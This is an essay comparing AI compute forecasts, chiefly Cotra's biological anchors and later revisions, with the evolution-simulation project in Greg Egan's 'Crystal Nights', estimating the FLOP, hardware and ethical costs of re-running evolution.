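Cotra's forecast put transformative AI around 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox used Epoch AI's data and projections to compare the growth rates in these models with what had happened. Alexander reports the results, and the forecast for raw computation can be calculated from them by division.

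| Growth per year | Forecast | Crox's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation in the largest run | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| The two combined | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Effective computation would grow about 600-fold in five years at the forecast rate and about 140,000-fold at the actual rate. Most of the error came from the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation needed to match the 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two or three years, reasoning that researchers working toward a transformative model wouldn't have such a clear target. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic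 progress than on any other main part of her model.

Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour, since correcting two inputs was enough to produce a forecast that now looks reasonable. He also credits Hobbhahn with noticing in 2022 that the model treated such inputs as single fixed values, which made it overconfident.

Cotra stated the anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so algorithmic progress since then also changes the comparison. With five years of threefold improvement per year, Grok 4's training is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, but about two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon neural-network anchor and twelve below the evolution anchor.

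The forecast's record is no test of that anchor. According to Alexander, removing every anchor except a human brain that plans over hours or days barely changes the model's dates. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, four orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure, and nothing in his argument depends on it.)

### Cotra's revisions

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and Alexander thinks she would probably choose an earlier date now. In 2026 she revised her forecasts of what AI can do, which are easier to check. On 14 January she forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By 5 March, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours on this measure, she called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She added that the measure might stop making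 sense at that length, because people usually split projects of several weeks into smaller pieces.

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the result may apply more to code than to language in general.

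AI may be contributing to the faster progress. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Cotra's 2020 forecast did not include a term for AI speeding up its own development.

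## The project in Egan's "Crystal Nights" set against the estimates

The billionaire in Egan's *Crystal Nights* attempts the full re-run, which nobody has done in reality. The story gives his shortcuts and a rough timetable, which are enough to estimate how much computation his project would need.

In "Crystal Nights", the billionaire Daniel Cliff believes that whoever first builds powerful AI will be able to enslave everyone else. His staff build a simulated world called Sapphire and evolve creatures in it called Phites. He hopes the Phites will become clever enough to design better computers and fight on his side. They do become clever enough, but they use what they have learned to escape from him.

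### The crystal and the maze

The simulation runs on a "three-dimensional photonic crystal", a single processor that uses light instead of electrons. It is five centimetres square and five millimetres thick, and each one costs about half a billion dollars. Egan doesn't give its speed. Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher whom Cliff wants to hire, tests it with standard benchmarks and then with programs whose steps have to run one after another. The speed is the same both times, so she concludes that it is one very fast processor, not thousands of slower ones working together.

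This result is hard to reconcile with physics. If the crystal ran even 10^18 steps a second, one after another, light would travel only 0.3 nanometres during each step, about the width of an atom, so a signal could barely leave one component before the next step began. But the project doesn't need that speed, because millions of simulated brains can run in parallel.

Dehghani is impressed by the machine but doesn't think it will help her. She tells Cliff that AI is a maze, that speed alone won't get anyone through it, and that she is held back by a lack of insight. Cliff answers that he wrote a program for solving mazes when he was twelve. She replies that such programs work on small mazes, and that in half a day she could design a maze that would defeat his program even if it ran on the crystal.

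The arithmetic supports her. If every fork in a maze has two branches and nothing marks the right one, each extra fork doubles the search. A computer a billion times faster can handle only about thirty more forks in the same time.

Cliff answers that evolution got through the maze without any insight. He plans to improve on its blind search by making selection "a great deal more refined" and variation more targeted. This is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, with the added assumption that designed selection greatly reduces the computation needed. It works if a path of small improvements leads to intelligence, because selection can then favor the right variants at most steps, and a fast computer can run through those steps quickly. If intelligence arose on Earth by luck, Dehghani is right and the crystal won't help much. Neither of them can tell which is true from the fact that people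 exist.

### Sapphire's shortcuts

Most of Cliff's shortcuts correspond to a cost that appears somewhere in the published estimates.

| Shortcut | Cost it reduces |
|---|---|
| Simple, game-like physics, with the stars as a painted backdrop | Simulating the surroundings |
| Bodies built of "beads" instead of cells | Simulating bodies and their chemistry |
| Creatures that copy each other's anatomy | The number of generations |
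| Culls of unpromising species | The number of brains running at once |
| Rewinding to an earlier point | Starting again after bad luck |
| Environments that reward tools and language | Selection for traits other than intelligence |

Beads are small spheres, larger than cells, with a few simple properties and no internal chemistry. Plants make more of them in sunlight, animals get them by eating, and the beads never mutate. If a Phite's body has a million beads, and the computer updates each one 1,000 times a second at 100 FLOP per update, simulating the body takes 10^11 FLOP/s, which an ordinary graphics card can easily supply. Simulating a human-sized body atom by atom would require tracking 10^28 atoms.

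Phites can see beads and rearrange them. Two parents pool their spare beads and sculpt an infant, partly by copying each other's bodies. They can also copy strangers. In one scene, some blue Phites catch a pink one, dissect it alive and study the breathing system that helps its species in thin air. A few of the blues will try the design on themselves, and if it works, the whole tribe will copy it.

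Ordinary inheritance is much slower. A mutation that gives its carriers 10 percent more offspring takes about 300 generations to spread through ten million animals, and it normally can't pass to another species. Lucien Crace, who runs the project for Cliff, points out that no lemur ever dissected an eagle and copied its abilities.

The saving depends on stolen organs usually working in their new owners. In most encodings they wouldn't, for the same reason that a random piece of one program rarely works in the middle of another. So before evolution begins, someone has to design an encoding for bodies and brains that tolerates such borrowing. Egan's engineers have one, and it may be their most valuable asset, but he doesn't say how they found it.

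Cliff's culls supply little of the information needed to build a brain. After the scene with the pink Phite, he keeps the few thousand blues and pinks nearby and erases the other ten million Phites on the planet. Choosing roughly one in 3,000 provides only about twelve bits of information. A cull can direct the project towards a promising species and free the computer from running the rest, but nearly all the detail of a working brain still has to come from selection among individual Phites. Cliff deliberately keeps both species in an arms race so that competition will keep the blues sharp.

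He also stores enough information to bring back lost species, and several times he rewinds the simulation and tries a different path. This lets him undo his mistakes and keep lucky steps.

All of this requires someone or something to recognise progress. Between culls, automated tools monitor the simulation and alert the staff to interesting developments. Later, software called the Thought Police finds and encourages the beginnings of writing, mathematics and science. In Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of reviews and reader discussion, one contributor calls this too much of a hand-wave because the story doesn't explain how the software does it. The complaint is fair and also applies to real proposals. A fitness function for early mathematics would have to detect mathematics in the brains or behaviour of creatures that have no word for it.

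### Where the shortcuts run out

Eighteen months into the project, the Phites can work out what other Phites know. By the end of the second year, some species use simple tools, build crude shelters and grow plants, and they are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees. Crace gets this far by building a succession of environments that reward each new ability.

Language is harder to evolve. Crace blights the main crops and then offers a new food that is hard to get, such as a plant that needs complicated preparation or a clever and vicious animal. Only Phites that plan and communicate well should be able to eat. Group after group starves, and mutated relatives replace them.

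This fits Lenski and colleagues' experiment with Avida, in which the most complex function never evolved without rewards for simpler ones. Cliff uses famines to offer a large reward for a step that may be too large. In the end he stops pretending to know what he is doing and has the crystal test one random mutation after another. After some months, this brute-force search produces the step he most wanted.

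When Cliff learns that the Phites talk about grief, he makes them immortal and reduces their fertility to zero. This ends natural selection in Sapphire, and from then on he can shape only the Phites' ideas. The evolutionary part of the project therefore takes between two and three years. He freezes the simulation for another eighteen months while his staff write the Thought Police.

The story gives Sapphire's speed only after this point, when the Phites can think "millions of times faster" than people. If Sapphire also ran a million times faster than real time in the earlier years, two and a half years of running the crystal would simulate 2.5 million years. Animals on Earth took about 600 million years to get from the first nervous systems to people, so the Phites would have to evolve about 240 times as fast.

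The Phites may have had more time than that. A computer that can run clever brains at a million times real-life speed could run simpler ones even faster, and the early Phites were probably simple. It's also unclear how complex the first ones were. They already look like crabs when they first appear, and the readers in Vector's discussion disagreed about whether the project began with large creatures or something much more basic. If the staff designed the first crabs by hand, they skipped a large part of what evolution had to do.

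The timetable for culture is easier to believe. After the Phites improve their own brains, they invent computers in six days, with Sapphire running more slowly than usual. Six days at a million times real time is about 16,000 years, somewhat longer than people took to get from the first farms to the first computers.

### How much computation the project needs

The estimate that follows isn't Egan's. Two of its inputs come from the story, the ten million Phites erased in the cull and the millionfold speed-up. The third is an assumption that each brain takes 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure for a person. The crystal then needs a speed of

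10^7 Phites × 10^14 FLOP/s per brain × 10^6 = 10^27 FLOP/s

That is equivalent to a billion one-exaflop computers, or about 450 million LineShines. Over two and a half years, the total is 8×10^34 FLOP, or roughly 10^35.

This total is about a millionth of Cotra's evolution anchor. Running fewer animals accounts for four of the six orders of magnitude. Ten million Phites take 10^21 FLOP/s without the speed-up, whereas Cotra estimates 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at one time. The shorter history accounts for the other two, since 2.5 million years is less than a hundredth of the 10^16 seconds that Cotra used. Egan's story assumes that so few creatures and so little time would be enough, and the calculation doesn't show that they would be.

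The crystal is also far beyond any hardware that anyone expects. It supplies more than 10^26 FLOP per dollar, over a thousand times what a dollar buys at any point in Cotra's forecast. With chips as efficient as an H100, 10^27 FLOP/s would take nearly twenty times as much power as the whole world uses. Even at the Landauer limit, with 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP at room temperature, it would take about three gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. The crystal, which is the size of a biscuit, would have to give off all of that as heat. The limit applies to computers that use light as well as those that use electrons. A reversible computer could avoid it, but Egan doesn't suggest that the crystal is one.

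About 300,000 data centers as large as Colossus 2 could match the crystal's speed on paper, but they couldn't replace it because signals between their chips would take too long. At a million times normal speed, a single Phite's brain needs 10^20 FLOP/s, or 50,000 H100s. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take a few thousandths of a second, so in the sped-up brain they would have to arrive within a few billionths of a second. Light travels about a metre in that time, and 50,000 chips fill a much larger space.

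The data centers could perform the same total FLOP by running many more Phites at a lower speed, but evolution would take longer because each generation has to follow the one before it. At a hundred times normal speed, 2.5 million years of evolution would take 25,000 years, however many Phites ran side by side. Published totals such as 10^41 FLOP don't account for this time, which could rule out an otherwise feasible re-run.

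### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total in two and a half years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 8×10^34 |
| Brains like a fruit fly's, at 10^8 FLOP/s | 10^21 | 8×10^28 |
| Brains like a person's, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^28 | 8×10^35 |
| A billion Phites | 10^29 | 8×10^36 |
| 600 million years of evolution in Sapphire | 2×10^29 | 2×10^37 |
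| An Earth-sized world, with a graphics card for every 100 square metres | 5×10^30 | 4×10^38 |

Colossus 2 could do the computation in the fruit-fly row in less than a year, so an early stage of Cliff's project, with ten million simple creatures evolving for 2.5 million years, may already be feasible. This holds only if simulating their surroundings takes little more computation than simulating their brains. Giving each creature a graphics card, at the 10^12 FLOP/s per card assumed in the last row, would multiply the total by ten thousand. It is also unknown whether the creatures would be any cleverer at the end.

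The last row shows that the world takes up a larger share of the computation when there are fewer animals. A world at this level of detail added only about 50 percent to Cotra's total, because 10^21 worms shared it. With ten million Phites, the same world takes 5,000 times as much computation as all their brains. Cliff would need a much smaller planet, or software that fills in the detail only where a Phite is looking. Simulating just 100 square metres around each Phite would add 1 percent to the computation for their brains.

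Estimates for the human brain vary even more widely than the table suggests. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, cites figures from 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Using the lowest and highest figures in the calculation gives totals of about 10^34 and 10^46 FLOP, the second of which is well above Cotra's anchor. Spigler notes that the highest figures are mostly for copying a brain in detail, which is unlikely to be the most efficient way to build an intelligent agent.

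Spigler does a similar calculation for a society of simulated agents that speeds up scientific research. Ten agents running at ten times normal speed, at 10^16 FLOP/s each, need 10^18 FLOP/s. LineShine is already faster than that. For up to a few hundred agents at higher speeds, the figure rises to 10^21 FLOP/s, a millionth of the crystal's speed. Spigler's society starts with agents that are already as intelligent as people, whereas almost all the computation in Cliff's project goes into finding such agents.

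### The same idea without the shortcuts

In *Permutation City*, published fourteen years before *Crystal Nights*, Egan (1994) imagined a re-run that starts with something like a bacterium and gets no help along the way. It takes place in the Autoverse, a simulated universe divided into cubes smaller than atoms. Each cube holds a whole number from 0 to 255. At every time step, the computer calculates each cube's new number from its current number and those of its neighbours. Atoms, molecules and living things are patterns in these numbers.

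The Autoverse has simpler physics than the real world, with only 32 kinds of atom. But it has no equivalent of beads, so the computer has to compute every cube in a body to find out what the body does. In the novel, a modest simulation can hold several thousand bacteria.

Paul Durham, an insurance salesman, pays the programmer Maria Deluca to design a whole Autoverse planet, along with a first organism that could evolve into higher forms of life. Deluca assumes it's only a thought experiment. All the computers on Earth could simulate little more than a tide pool, and a machine that could simulate the planet would be far bigger than the planet.

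That is about right. Durham suggests a planet with a surface of 30 million square kilometres, 6 percent of Earth's. If bacteria were as common there as on Earth, the planet would have about 3×10^29 of them, enough to fill 10^26 modest simulations. Even if each simulation needed only a one-litre computer, the computers would take up a hundred times the volume of the Earth.

Durham avoids this problem with a computer that keeps building more of itself and, once started, needs no physical machine. Unlimited computation makes Cliff's shortcuts unnecessary, and intelligent life evolves on the planet without anyone choosing the survivors. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions about the novel, Egan writes that he doesn't take the idea behind this computer very seriously, though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

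The novel also illustrates a risk of simplifying physics. Autoverse bacteria make plenty of copying errors but hardly ever adapt. Strain after strain dies out under stresses that a real bacterium would overcome within a few dozen generations. One reason is that some parts of their genes are prone to particular errors, so most mutants repeat the same unsuccessful changes. The inventor of the Autoverse spent much of his last fifteen years trying to find out why natural selection was so rare there. Deluca eventually gets one strain to adapt, but Sapphire could easily have had the same problem. A world that takes little computation to run is no use if nothing in it can evolve, and engineers might have to run it for a long time before they found out.

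### What a story can show

Egan doesn't present his fiction as forecasting. In a 2009 interview for *Aurealis*, he told Russell Blackford that all science fiction writers gloss over some of the details of how their technology works, and that they choose whatever lets them tell the story they want. He complained about people who conclude that an idea must be practical because it doesn't obviously break the laws of physics, a standard he considered good enough only for fiction.

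The Phites in *Crystal Nights* learn to talk because Egan decided that they would, so the story isn't evidence that a re-run would succeed. Readers see only a project that worked, and they can't infer from it how many projects like Cliff's would fail or whether ten million creatures are enough.

The story is more useful as a specification. A writer who describes the project from day to day must decide what the bodies are made of, who notices progress and what happens when selection stalls, all of which the estimates in FLOP can leave out. Some of these details, like the surroundings, take a lot of computation, and others, like an encoding in which borrowed organs work, need knowledge that nobody has. The calculation can then show how much the project relies on each one.

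### The number of lives

Re-running evolution would create a vast number of creatures, some of which may be able to suffer. If a Phite lives for ten years, a population of ten million over 2.5 million years adds up to 2.5 trillion Phites, about 25 times the number of people who have ever lived. Cotra's total covers far more animals, around 5×10^30 if each nematode lives for three weeks, but it is easier to doubt that a nematode feels anything. Designed selection saves computation by replacing the worms with fewer, cleverer creatures, which may make the moral problem worse. Dehghani refuses the job because, she says, nobody deliberately inflicted the suffering of our ancestors, and Cliff has no right to inflict it on anyone else. Egan had reached the same view by 2007, when he wrote that his greatest regret about *Permutation City* was treating the evolution of intelligent life in the Autoverse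 uncritically. He doesn't object to genetic algorithms that produce programs for simple tasks, but thinks that breeding and killing millions of sentient programs "would be an abomination". One reader in Vector's discussion doubted that Phites could suffer, since a program can keep score without feeling pain. Others replied that the Phites have simulated brains with an evolutionary history, and that pain could arise in them as it did in animals. If so, it would be hard to remove the pain without slowing the search. Cliff considers making starvation quicker, but Crace warns him that this would reduce the chance of success, because the long period of hunger drives the Phites to try something new.
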